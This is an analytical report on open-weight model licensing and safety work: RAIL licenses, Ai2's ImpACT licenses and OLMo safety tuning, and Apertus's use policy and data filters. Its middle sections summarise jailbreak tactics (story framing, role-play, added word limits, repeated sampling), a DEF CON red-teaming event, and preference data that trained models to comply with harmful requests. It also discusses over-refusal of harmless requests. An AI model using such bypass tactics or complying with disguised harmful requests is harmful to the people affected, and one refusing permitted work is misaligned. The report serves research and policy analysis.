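Better drafting could fix much of this. Mitchell suggests that a stronger license could require companies like OtherCorp to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the original developer, and could give victims an explicit right to sue. But all of these rights would still need a legal basis, which may not exist.

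#### Whether copyright covers the weights

Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that American copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. They start from the Copyright Office's position on AI-generated pictures and text. The Office compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, because the user describes what to depict but the machine determines how. Henderson and Lemley think training is at least as remote from authorship, since a developer chooses only the data and the method.

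A developer could reply that a model is a kind of database of its training material, and that copyright can sometimes protect databases. Henderson and Lemley call this argument tenuous, and it would be awkward for developers who are telling other courts that their models don't store copies of copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley also cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about copyright in model weights under Canadian and EU law.

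Even if copyright does cover weights, a use restriction may not be enforceable under it. American courts distinguish between a condition on permission to copy, which a copyright owner can enforce through an infringement claim, and a separate promise, which is enforceable only as a contract. At least one appeals court also requires a condition to have some connection to the rights that copyright grants, such as the right to copy or distribute. A ban on harassment, for example, has little to do with copying. BigCode's license makes compliance an express condition, which helps show that its use restrictions are more than promises but does not obviously connect them to those rights.

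#### What a contract can do alone

Without copyright protection, a lost license label matters much more. OtherCorp has a contract with the stranger in Mitchell's example if he accepted its terms, but if he downloaded a copy that someone had re-uploaded under an MIT label, he probably has no contract with anyone that forbids harassment.

Even a model's developer may not ask users to agree to its terms. Henderson and Lemley reproduce a Hugging Face page, run by Stability AI, that offered the company's model without linking to any terms.

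Even where a contract exists, an American court might refuse to enforce it. Federal copyright law can override state contract law when a contract restricts copying that copyright law leaves free to everyone. Lawyers call this preemption, and courts disagree about how far it goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced the terms that came with a database, reasoning that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court would not let a contract give it control over copying them.

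Restrictions on responsible use have a better chance of being enforced than a ban on building competing models. A clause against impersonation, for example, protects people's identity and privacy, which is not the purpose of copyright law. Henderson and Lemley expect public policy to influence judges too, and think a few highly specific clauses could survive. Vague ones would have more trouble. They consider blanket bans on medical diagnosis arguably harmful to society, which would not help a developer trying to enforce the medical clause in BLOOM's license. Preemption by copyright law is a question of American law, so a European consortium suing at home would face different rules.

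Winning a lawsuit over a license breach might not achieve much. BigScience gives its model away, so it would struggle to show that a breach cost it money. Mitchell notes that a court can take only what the defendant has, which may be no more than a promise to stop. Laws against computer hacking are unlikely to help, since someone who downloaded the weights lawfully already has access to all of them.

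### The enforcement record

There was no known court case under a RAIL by 2025, when McDuff and colleagues wrote that courts had not tested the clauses. The same year, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms of any kind, despite clear evidence of misuse.

Developers of image models have had opportunities to enforce their licenses. Licenses for Stable Diffusion and similar models almost always contain terms that would forbid making sexual images of people without their consent, yet many people have used the models to make them. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a model developer, sued the operators of websites that made such images. The suit relied on California's business law.

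The closest a developer came to enforcement was in 2023, when Meta sent takedown requests under copyright law to remove unofficial copies of its first Llama model. It gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests. Meta was trying to control who had the model, which is easier to observe than how people use it, and it had far more money for lawyers than a university consortium has.

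Without lawsuits, there is no known case of a RAIL forcing a user to stop. That doesn't prove the clauses are worthless, since developers may avoid suing because they fear losing and setting a precedent, or because persuasion works well enough.

### What the clauses might do without lawsuits

Supporters of use restrictions can answer that most rules work without anyone going to court. Mitchell, who is critical of the drafting, agrees that a credible legal threat can deter people who read the terms and have something to lose. Henderson and Lemley think corporate users may comply to avoid litigation, even if they would win. They cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, which found that people feel they should keep contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them.

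Some evidence suggests that the clauses have become a professional norm. Licenses from BigScience, Meta and Google forbid harassment in similar language. PEReN, a French government center that advises on digital regulation, prefers highly open models whose licenses still prohibit unethical use. The lawyers who complained about BLOOM's wording had evidently read the license. But this evidence concerns only what developers write and what careful companies worry about. None of these studies compares misuse of a restricted model with misuse of a similar unrestricted one, a comparison needed to show that the norm reduces harm.

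A norm that works mainly on conscientious people can also deter safety research. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids intentionally removing the model's safety measures, with no exception for good-faith researchers. A scientist who wants to test how easily the safeguards can be removed may obey, while someone who wants to misuse the model ignores the policy. Henderson and Lemley cite this as a reason not to rely on such terms, even as a signal.

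A host may also cite a license as grounds for removing a model, which has happened at least once. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a fine-tuned singing model based on the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Its staff cited a clause in the license of an underlying project and judged that the model was clearly serving political purposes. Although the license was custom rather than a standard RAIL, the case shows that a restriction can carry over to derivative models and have a practical effect without a lawsuit. It also shows the limits of relying on a host. Hugging Face could see this model's subject on its public page, but it can't see what someone does with an ordinary-looking model at home. And because the host decides which complaints to act on, a clause written to prevent harm may be used mainly against politically awkward models.

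The clauses may benefit developers most. Mitchell suggests that a developer may want "social absolution", meaning that others won't blame it for what people do with its model. For example, when an American government agency asked whether open models could undermine fairness in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta replied in part that its Llama 2 policy prohibits certain high-risk uses. This shows that a company will cite its restrictions in its own defense, but not that they would protect it in court. A developer can cite restrictions even if they don't work, so regulators should give them little weight without evidence of compliance.

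### Tools for tracking compliance

McDuff and colleagues accept that evidence of compliance is missing. They argue that without better tools people will grow cynical about the licenses and break them more often. Their 2025 paper proposes public channels for reporting violations, along with two technical methods. Fingerprinting hides a recognizable response in a model so that its developer can identify copies, and watermarking puts a detectable pattern in the model's output.

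The paper does not test whether any of these proposals catches violations. A fingerprint might reveal that a chatbot runs on BLOOM, but somebody would still have to find out whether the chatbot gives medical advice. Text watermarks usually depend on how the software picks each word, so a person running the weights can switch them off. Reporting channels look more promising for public services, where users can see what the model is doing, though a small academic team would need time and money to investigate complaints.

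Lost license labels are much easier to fix. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licenses of a model's sources next to its own and warn people when they conflict. The sites already have some of the necessary information, although only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets. Jewitt and colleagues' results suggest that many developers drop restrictions by accident. Warnings would help these developers but would not stop people who knowingly ignore the restrictions.

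McDuff and colleagues expect that developers who cannot track violations may instead train a model to perform badly in areas they want to keep off limits. This would not depend on users reading the license, but it would also deny the model's help in those areas to people with a good reason to use it.

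## Ai2's OLMo: a risk-graded license withdrawn, and safety tuning done in the open

Ai2 planned to release its OLMo models under a license that was stricter than BLOOM's in several ways. It launched the first models without that license in February 2024 and removed it from their training data in April. Ai2 now relies mostly on safety tuning. It also publishes its tuning data, which has let outside researchers trace some of the models' unsafe answers to particular training examples.

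### Licenses graded by risk

Ai2 named its 2023 ImpACT licenses after four of its values: impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency. In *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*, Dumas, Nam and colleagues objected to the usual practice of choosing a license by the type of thing released. Public web pages and health records can both be released as datasets, but the health records could do far more harm. Ai2 therefore graded each dataset or model, which it called an artifact, as low, medium or high risk, and the grade determined the license. The scheme did not cover code, which remained under ordinary open-source terms.

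A group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists at Ai2 set the grades. They estimated the likelihood and severity of six kinds of harm: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, deliberate misuse such as fraud, harm to people who trust a chatbot too much, and wider damage to society and the environment. They also considered how novel each artifact was, presumably because releasing something people can already get elsewhere adds little risk.

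A summary by Ai2 sets out what each grade allowed:

| Risk grade | Use and modify it privately | Share the original | Share a modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | Yes | No | No |

The medium grade has no equivalent in BLOOM's license. A university could fine-tune a medium-risk model and publish the result, but it could not repost the original model. Anyone who wanted the original had to get it from Ai2 and accept the terms directly, so Ai2 didn't have to rely on others to pass them on. Ai2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) went further and gave Ai2 ownership of whatever the user built.

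The low- and high-risk licenses contain the same six bans. Users may not use an artifact for military or nuclear weapons, for military surveillance, or for real-time biometric identification by police in public places. They may not publish machine-written text without a notice, or use a model for predictive policing and similar predictions in justice and immigration. The last ban covers fully automated decisions, but only when the user has skipped the industry's normal checks and safeguards.

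BLOOM's thirteen restrictions did not mention weapons, but they covered harassment, disinformation and medical advice, none of which has its own clause on Ai2's list. Dumas and colleagues had reviewed earlier lists to identify which bans the law already covered and which were too ambiguous to enforce. Under Ai2's list, the clinic in the earlier example could have used a low-risk model to build and sell its triage tool, as long as patients knew that a machine had written the advice and the clinic had either tested the tool properly or kept a person involved.

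Dumas and colleagues classed ImpACT as an OpenRAIL, but only the low-risk version qualifies, because the other two forbid sharing the original.

### Impact reports and public naming

Before releasing a modified low-risk artifact, developers had to tell Ai2 what it was for, usually through a Derivative Impact Report, an online form that Ai2 expected to take a few minutes. Its topics included intended uses, funding, energy consumption and the origin of the data. Ai2 could publish the answers, and it asked developers to post them publicly.

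Developers might hesitate to list their data sources in public if a rival could sue them over the list. The license therefore ends a licensee's rights immediately if the licensee sues someone based on that person's report. This protects developers only from other licensees. An author who found his books in a report but had never used anything from Ai2 could sue without losing any license rights.

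Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) gives users who violate it 30 days to fix the violation after Ai2 notifies them. After that, Ai2 may end the license, and the user must then delete every copy of the original and stop using any modified version that breaks the bans. If the user broke one of the six bans, Ai2 may also name them in a public notice. BLOOM's license had no such termination clause.

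Dumas and colleagues expected this kind of community pressure to enforce the license more than lawsuits would. They took the idea from open-source software, where norms have been effective. Public naming is a serious threat to a university laboratory or a company with customers. It would matter much less to an anonymous harasser, whom Ai2 would have to identify before it could name him.

The license also addresses the difficulty of proving a financial loss over something given away. Users agree that a breach would harm Ai2 irreparably and that Ai2 may ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the breach. A judge would not have to accept that the harm was irreparable, but Ai2 could cite the user's agreement in its argument.

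The license is weaker in how it defines a derivative. In Ai2's summary, a model trained on an Ai2 dataset is a derivative of that dataset, but the definition in the January 2024 license covers only modified data and whatever American copyright law treats as a derivative work. A model trained on the dataset may be neither, so a company that trained one could have argued that it didn't have to report to Ai2 or pass on the bans.

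Ai2 hoped others would adopt the scheme. Jennifer Dumas, Ai2's general counsel, told GeekWire she would love someone to modify the license to fit their own values.

### The change to Apache 2.0 and ODC-BY

Ai2 revised the ImpACT licenses in January 2024. Weeks later it released the first OLMo models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. According to Interconnects, a newsletter by an Ai2 researcher who worked on the project, the code was also under Apache 2.0, and only Dolma, the training dataset, was under ImpACT.

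For about ten weeks, the training data therefore had stricter terms than the model. Anyone could download OLMo and use it for any lawful purpose, including military surveillance, but researchers had to accept the bans to study Dolma, the text it was trained on. One reader of the newsletter welcomed the release but noted that getting Dolma still meant agreeing to a form.

In *Making a switch* (2024), Ai2 ended this arrangement on April 15 by moving Dolma to ODC-BY, a data license that lets people copy, change and redistribute a dataset if they credit its source. Ai2 explained that researchers had used Dolma in ways it had not expected, such as predicting what closed models were trained on, training multilingual models and trying out cheaper training methods. Their feedback had persuaded Ai2 that this work needed a more flexible license.

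None of those three uses breaks any of the six bans, so the obstacle was presumably the license's other requirements. At least on Ai2's broad reading of "derivative", a team training a multilingual model on Dolma would have had to report the model to Ai2 and include the bans in its own license, so it could not have released the model under plain Apache 2.0. Dolma had been the exception, since Ai2 had released several earlier datasets under ODC-BY.

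People who had accepted the old terms could also use Dolma under ODC-BY without downloading it again, and they could relicense anything they had made from it.

Ai2 gained wider use of its data and a model family that others could combine with open-source software. It gave up the bans and the right to name violators, although nobody knows whether either would have changed anyone's behavior. Losing the impact reports probably matters more, because researchers still know very little about what people do with open models. The reports would have created a public record of intended uses, even if dishonest developers lied or didn't participate. Eight months with one dataset was too short to find out whether developers would fill them in.

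### Use guidelines and public money

Ai2 has kept Apache 2.0 for the weights of its later models, including Olmo 3. It also publishes *Responsible use guidelines* (2024), which cover all its models, datasets and online services. Their list of disallowed uses is much longer than ImpACT's and includes harassment, malware, phishing, spam, political campaigning, and decisions about people without a human in the loop. Some entries cover unintended conduct, such as perpetuating racism. Military use, the most distinctive item on the ImpACT list, has no entry of its own.

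The guidelines exempt anyone using the tools solely for scientific research, so a scientist may try to break Olmo's safeguards for that purpose. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 made no such exception.

It's much less clear whom the guidelines bind. As with the Apertus use policy, a person who gets the weights from a third party under Apache 2.0 has never agreed to the guidelines. Ai2's stated remedy is to end a user's access, which works for its own website but not for a copy on someone's computer. The guidelines are best understood as rules for Ai2's services and a statement of its wishes for other uses of the models.

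Ai2 has asked users for explicit agreement to its guidelines in at least one case, on the download page of its guard model, WildGuard. In June 2024, Hugging Face user Mihaiii pointed out in *The link to the AI2 responsible user guidelines is broken* that the page required agreement to guidelines nobody could read. Ai2 staff supplied a working link.

Ai2 is a private nonprofit that now receives some public money. In August 2025, the US government's National Science Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA jointly awarded $152 million to Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, a project led by Noah Smith of Ai2, according to Ai2 (2025).

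### Collecting jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes

Ai2 has almost no legal control over the weights, so it relies on safety tuning. This tuning needs many examples of harmful requests, including disguised ones, because a model trained to refuse only blunt requests may comply when someone rewords them.

In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Ai2 researchers and their colleagues describe WildTeaming, their method for producing disguised harmful requests. A language model first goes through logs of real chatbot conversations and picks out the tactics people used to get around refusals, such as putting a request inside a story or giving the chatbot a character to play. A language model then rewrites a plain harmful request using several of these tactics at once. Filters discard rewrites that have drifted off the subject or are no longer harmful. The resulting attacks resemble what real users attempt,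 and the software can produce far more of them than a human red team could write.

The researchers used this method to make WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 prompts with model answers. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes its four parts, which combine harmful or harmless content with plain or jailbreak-style wording.

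The harmless prompts are meant to prevent over-refusal, in which a model turns down reasonable requests because they look dangerous. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, because the request contains the word "kill". Harmless prompts in jailbreak style address the similar mistake of refusing role-play or crime fiction, which many people request without wanting anything dangerous.

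The mixture works because a prompt's style no longer predicts whether it is harmful. Suppose the training set contained 1,000 role-play prompts, all harmful. A model could get every one right by refusing all role-play, without learning anything about harm. If the developer adds 1,000 harmless role-play prompts with helpful answers, that rule is wrong half the time, and the model can do better only by basing its response on what the user is asking for.

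A third dataset, CoCoNot, covers requests that a model should decline or question for reasons other than danger, such as questions that rest on a false premise or tasks the model cannot do.

### The WildGuard model

WildGuard is a separate model with 7 billion parameters that Ai2 trained to classify whether a user's prompt is harmful, whether a chatbot's response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. A host can use the first classification to block a request before it reaches the chatbot, and the second to withhold an answer. Researchers use the third to count refusals in tests without reading thousands of answers.

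*HoloAegis* (2026) compared WildGuard with two other guard models on the same test items. It measured AUC, the probability that a guard gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher danger score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect guard has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. WildGuard scored 0.963 on ToxicChat and 0.982 on XSTest, which checks whether a system can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them. It scored only 0.789 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

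*HoloAegis* promotes a rival guard, which beat WildGuard on HarmBench with a score of 0.987. But the rival scored only 0.625 on XSTest, and Google's ShieldGemma only 0.340 on HarmBench, so WildGuard's lowest score was the highest of the three. WildGuard's weights also need 14 gigabytes of memory, compared with 3.2 megabytes for the rival, and using it to check every prompt and answer for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo could roughly double a host's computing costs.

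### Hackers test OLMo and WildGuard

In August 2024, Ai2 let the public attack OLMo and WildGuard together at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports over two days, and the organizers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the perspective of the people who judged the reports, most of whom came from Ai2 and its partner, the UL Research Institutes.

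The judges wanted evidence of systematic flaws, where the model reliably failed to match its documentation. The hackers mostly brought single prompts that had produced something harmful. A single success might be bad luck, since a model's answers vary. At first the judges rejected such reports, but this discouraged people, so the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants then realized they could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for individual ones. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts and again when they stopped paying for them, but he eventually learned to document general failures and left with $2,350.

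The judges also found a fault in their own setup. They had expected the system to return a fixed refusal when WildGuard flagged a request, but it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. This made jailbreaks easier. Testing either model alone would not reveal a weakness in the connection between them, and every host that uses WildGuard has to build that connection itself.

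A second participant, a policy researcher, asked OLMo for legal advice because Ai2 had claimed in the documentation that the model supported all common uses. OLMo readily gave advice, sometimes with invented content. Ai2 then changed the documentation to rule out legal advice.

McGregor and colleagues contrast two ways of writing such documentation. A developer can permit everything and then rule out uses that turn out badly, as Ai2 did here, or list the uses it has evidence for and treat all others as unsupported. They favor combining the two in some way. The second method reflects more accurately what the developer has tested, although it fits awkwardly with a license that permits everything.

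The event was a limited test of an open-weight model. Most participants typed prompts into a web page, and the organizers provided no tools for automated attacks or for attacks that use the weights. An attacker who downloads the weights can use such tools.

### Safety data in the Tülu 3 and Olmo recipes

Ai2's general recipe for post-training is called Tülu 3. It runs supervised fine-tuning first, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OLMo 2 followed the same stages, and Olmo 3 reuses the safety prompts that Ai2 had assembled for Tülu 3. The *Olmo 3* report gives the exact amounts for the 7-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers:

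| Source of prompts | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 41,100 | 5,616 |
| WildGuardMix (WildGuard's training data) | 38,315 | 5,338 |
| CoCoNot | 10,227 | 927 |
| All safety prompts | 89,642 (4.0%) | 11,881 (5.9%) |
| All prompts | 2,268,468 | 200,000 |

Reinforcement learning used roughly 100,000 more prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no category for safety.

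The prompts came from Ai2's own safety projects, but other companies' models wrote the answers. For fine-tuning, Ai2 gave the safety prompts to DeepSeek R1 and trained Olmo on R1's reasoning and replies. Olmo therefore learned to refuse largely where R1 refused. Ai2 filtered out responses with repetition, incomplete reasoning or Chinese political values, among other things, but these filters would not catch a fluent answer to a request that R1 should have refused.

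The DPO stage is more delicate. For each pair of a chosen and a rejected answer, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]), where r(answer) = log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

Here p_new is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and p_start is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to produce the chosen answer or less likely to produce the rejected one. Nothing in the formula refers to harm, so the model learns to prefer whichever answers were labeled as chosen.

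For OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, Ai2 had a range of models answer each prompt and used another language model to judge the answers. Too few models with open reasoning existed to do this for Olmo 3 Think. Ai2 instead used a method it calls delta learning, taking every chosen answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. The idea is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when imitating the better one would not help it.

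This makes sense for mathematics, where the larger model is nearly always better, but in safety a larger model may be better at giving help that it should refuse. If the large Qwen model answers a dangerous request in detail and the small one declines, the pair trains Olmo to comply.

### Ai2's safety scores

The newest release in the family is a set of five small base models for studying how models learn, which Ai2 announced in *Introducing Olmicro* on November 30, 2026. Ai2 reports their results in reading, mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions. Readers can find safety scores for the tuned models in the Olmo 3 generation.

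Ai2 combines several safety tests into one average. They include:

- HarmBench, whose full set has 200 straightforward harmful requests, 100 that come with background text, 100 that try to extract copyrighted material and 110 that use images
- WildGuardTest, the test portion of the WildGuard project's data
- jailbreak-style prompts from WildJailbreak
- XSTest, on which a model has to answer the harmless questions as well as refuse the harmful ones

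On a scale where 100 is perfect, the 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 65.8 over three runs after supervised fine-tuning, 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after reinforcement learning. Among similar reasoning models Ai2 tested the same way, Qwen 3 8B scored 68.3, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B 72.1, and a newer Qwen model 82.9. OpenThinker3, another 7-billion-parameter model, scored only 31.6. Olmo is therefore about average among safety-tuned models of its kind, and far better than OpenThinker3, which seems to have had little safety tuning.

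The average is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, it counts correct answers to harmless questions, so a model can improve its score by refusing less often as well as by refusing more. Second, some of the tests come from the same projects as the training data. Ai2 deletes a training example if it contains at least half of a test question's eight-token runs, which removes near-copies but not new prompts built with the same jailbreak tactics. High scores on those tests are therefore weaker evidence that a model resists kinds of attack Ai2 did not train on.

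Ai2 also measured how safety data affects other abilities. In small experiments with an OLMo 2 model, it compared a basic training mix of 100,000 reasoning examples with the same mix plus up to 100,000 safety examples. The average over nine benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 40.9. Almost all of the gain came from AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, which rose from 19.0 to 33.0. The basic mix contained no ordinary conversation, so any chat data would probably have raised that score. The average of the other eight benchmarks barely moved, from 41.7 to 41.9, although both coding scores fell, from 35.4 to 31.7 and from 34.7 to 33.1.

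Safety data at this scale therefore seems to reduce general ability only slightly. The nine benchmarks don't measure whether a model refuses too many harmless requests, so the data could still make it less helpful to users. XSTest measures this, but its result can't be separated from the single safety average.

### Unsafe behavior traced to the training data

Outside researchers have found problems that Ai2's averages did not reveal. *Data Attribution for LLM Safety* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests but complied when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers traced this unintended behavior to the preference data used for DPO. This is hard for a safety test to catch because a tester would be looking for clever disguises, not word limits.

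The interpretability company Goodfire found that DPO on either Tülu 3's preference data or Dolci, the collection behind Olmo 3, improved models' general performance but made them less robust to some harmful requests. Most of the experiments used Llama models, so the cause was the data, not a peculiarity of Olmo. In a September post about the work, Ai2 (2026) describes the same effect in Olmo, including when requests for dangerous instructions are presented as fiction.

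Goodfire traced part of the effect to Dolci pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer did not. Delta learning could easily produce such pairs, though Dolci's version for chat models also contains pairs ranked by a judge. The independent comparison of Olmo 3 checkpoints described earlier also found that DPO raised the Instruct model's rate of unsafe answers. Ai2's own scores for the Think model went up at this stage, but that model was trained on different pairs and tested on a different mix of benchmarks.

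Goodfire's method looks for behaviors that a preference dataset will strengthen, without needing a list of behaviors to check. It found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. These stories are harmless, but a safety team would be unlikely to test for them, and the same method could in principle expose something worse.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken refusals. Goodfire sent the smallest OLMo 2 model one harmful request 50,000 times before reinforcement learning, and it refused every time. Afterwards, it complied about once in 100 attempts. A person running the weights at home can repeat the request, and over 100 attempts the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). This was a single request to a small model, so the figure may not be typical.

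Researchers could do this work only because Ai2 publishes the preference pairs, the intermediate checkpoints and the training code. With only open weights, they could have seen that the model complied but not which training examples caused it to. This is the best argument for full openness as a safety measure, but it holds only if someone can use the findings to repair the model.

The evidence on repair is mixed. Ai2 describes how Goodfire tested targeted changes to the data, meant to restore refusals while keeping the general gains, but gives no figures for how well they worked. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* used four families of methods to identify the fine-tuning examples most responsible for a behavior, then removed them and retrained an OLMo model. For broad behaviors, this often worked worse than removing examples at random. The paper studied supervised fine-tuning,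 whereas Goodfire studied preference data, where a faulty pair may be easier to isolate.

### Dangerous capabilities

Nearly everything in this safety program concerns whether a model refuses harmful requests. Frontier developers also assess what a model could do if it didn't refuse, such as whether it could break into a computer network by itself or help a novice make a biological weapon. The distinction between refusal and capability matters more for Olmo than for a model behind an API, because anyone can use the base model or train the refusals away.

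The chat evaluation suite in the *Olmo 3* report is a poor substitute for such tests. It covers mathematics, programming, instruction following, general knowledge and science questions. A high score on graduate-level science may suggest dangerous knowledge, but nothing in the suite measures how much Olmo would help someone with a weapon or a cyberattack. Tests that do are expensive and need specialists. Even at DEF CON, the judges had to rely on the tools and expertise they had at hand to work out whether a chemical formula in a report was dangerous.

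A model of Olmo's size is well behind the frontier, so the risk is probably low today. But Ai2 is investing in agents, which are models that plan, use tools and act on their own, and this could change what it needs to test. An agent can do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless, while WildJailbreak and WildGuard handle one prompt and one answer at a time.

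## Apertus: a permissive license, a separate use policy, and safety left partly to deployers

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing center CSCS released the first version of Apertus in September 2025 and version 1.5 on July 24, 2026, both under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. They put their own conditions in a separate use policy, whose first version dealt with lawsuits and personal data. Most of their safety work went into the training data and preference tuning. They did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks, which they consider a job for whoever runs it.

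### The first use policy

In September 2025, anyone who wanted to download the tuned 8-billion-parameter model had to enter a name, country and affiliation and agree to the acceptable use policy. The form also recorded their location from their IP address. The model card, *Apertus*, reproduces the policy, which is only a few sentences long and lists no forbidden uses.

Its first term is an indemnity, under which users agree to cover ETH Zurich's and EPFL's legal costs and losses from any claim that a third party brings over the users' own use of Apertus.

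If the clinic from the BLOOM example built its triage tool from Apertus instead, it would break no term, because neither Apache 2.0 nor the policy forbids medical advice. But if a patient followed bad advice and sued ETH Zurich, the clinic would have to pay for the university's defense and any damages. BigScience tried to prevent this use, while the Swiss universities only decided who pays if it causes harm. An indemnity should make a company with assets more careful, but it has little effect on people who have no money or whom the universities can't find.

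The second term makes each user an "independent controller" of personal data, meaning they are legally responsible for how they process it. An employer who asks Apertus about a job applicant and stores the answer is responsible for that record. A commenter in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Apertus* thought this was redundant because data protection law applies anyway. The clause does at least state that the universities don't accept responsibility for what users do with such data.

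The third term concerns people who ask the developers to delete their data. The developers promised to publish a file that users could apply as a filter on the model's output, and advised users to download the latest filter every six months.

### Copies without the policy

As noted in the forum thread, the policy doesn't bind someone who gets the unmodified weights secondhand under Apache 2.0. For example, the clinic might post a copy of the weights on its website, and a firm might download them for a chat service. The firm has promised the universities nothing, so if one of the firm's customers sues ETH Zurich, the university can't demand that the firm pay. It could ask the clinic to pay, but the clinic's promise covers claims arising from its own use, and a court would have to decide whether posting a copy counts as use.

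Apache 2.0 still disclaims warranties and limits the universities' liability to the firm, although the injured customer never agreed to that license. The firm also has to obey data protection law whether or not it has seen the policy. So the gap mainly deprives the universities of their indemnity and the chance to tell users about deletion requests.

Requiring users to pass the use restrictions on to later users, as BLOOM does, would close the gap, but Apertus would then no longer be available on plain Apache 2.0 terms. One commenter already thought the indemnity might count as an additional restriction. The developers chose a license that open-source users recognize over a policy that reached everyone. The entry *Apertus* in an openness index supported by the Dutch Research Council lists the terms as Apache 2.0 and doesn't mention the policy.

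LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, offers a copy of Apertus with a built-in prompt that describes the model as released under Apache 2.0. Some redistributors pass the policy on anyway. Downloaders of *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only conversion of the newer model, must accept both Apache 2.0 and the Apertus policy. The official pages have also been inconsistent. In July 2026 the page for the larger 1.0 base model, *Apertus*, displayed no acceptance form, so people could apparently download those weights without accepting anything beyond the license.

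### From a promised filter to new weights

The filter the developers promised would have used hashes, which are short codes computed from a piece of text. A host would compute hashes for parts of the model's output and block any part whose hash was on a list. The developers could circulate this list without printing the protected details. The method has limits, since a different spelling produces a different hash, and someone could test guessed names against the list.

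The developers had still not provided a filter ten months after the release. For version 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative, which the three institutions run together, instead plans to handle deletion requests through its data filters and regular releases of new weights.

| | Apertus 1.0, September 2025 | Apertus 1.5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Where users find the policy | Its full text is on the download page | The download page links to a PDF |
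| What the gate collects | Name, country, affiliation and location | Email address and username |
| Response to deletion requests | A promised file for filtering output | Updated data filters and new weights |
| Advice to users | Apply the latest filter every six months | Download the latest weights every six months |

New weights are a slower remedy than a filter and may be a less effective one. The team made Apertus 1.5 by training 1.0 further, on another 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. If 1.0 had memorized someone's details, removing them from the later training data would prevent further training on them but would not reliably erase them from the weights. A developer can be much more confident that the details are gone after retraining from scratch, but that is far too expensive to do twice a year.

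Updating also takes work. A newsroom that has fine-tuned Apertus on its own archive, for example, has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing with every release. Many users will probably keep the version they already have working, especially those who got their copy elsewhere and never saw the advice.

### Filtering before pretraining

According to *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the Apertus team started with the data because users can train refusals away, and applied three filters before pretraining.

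The first filter removed material whose owners had opted out through robots.txt, a file websites use to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. The team collected these files in January 2025 from the most heavily represented websites and applied them to text going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. The filter follows owners' wishes but has little to do with whether a text is dangerous.

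To remove personal data, the team searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers and replaced each with a neutral marker. This method relies on fixed formats that software can recognize, so it leaves in names, home addresses and medical histories. The team skipped mathematics and code because the search produced too many false matches there.

The toxicity filter covered only nine of the 1,811 languages in Apertus's training data. For each of the nine, the team trained a classifier on labeled examples of violence, abuse, and bias based on race, gender, religion or disability. They then removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores, regardless of how much abusive text the language contained. The team did not apply this filter to code, mathematics or two educational collections that it considered already clean.

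None of these filters targeted dangerous technical knowledge. The toxicity classifier was meant to detect abuse, so it would probably keep a polite, accurate chemistry text that explained how to make a weapon.

The team also changed the training itself to reduce memorization. With a method called Goldfish loss, the model isn't trained to predict about 2% of tokens. The same tokens are skipped each time an identical passage appears, so the model never learns the complete wording. This prevented word-for-word recall of most test passages, even after the model had seen them 128 times. The method was less effective when two copies differed slightly, because even extra spacing can change which tokens are skipped, and the model can then learn from one copy what it missed in the other. It could memorize a person's biography this way if many websites reposted the text with small changes.

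### Preference tuning

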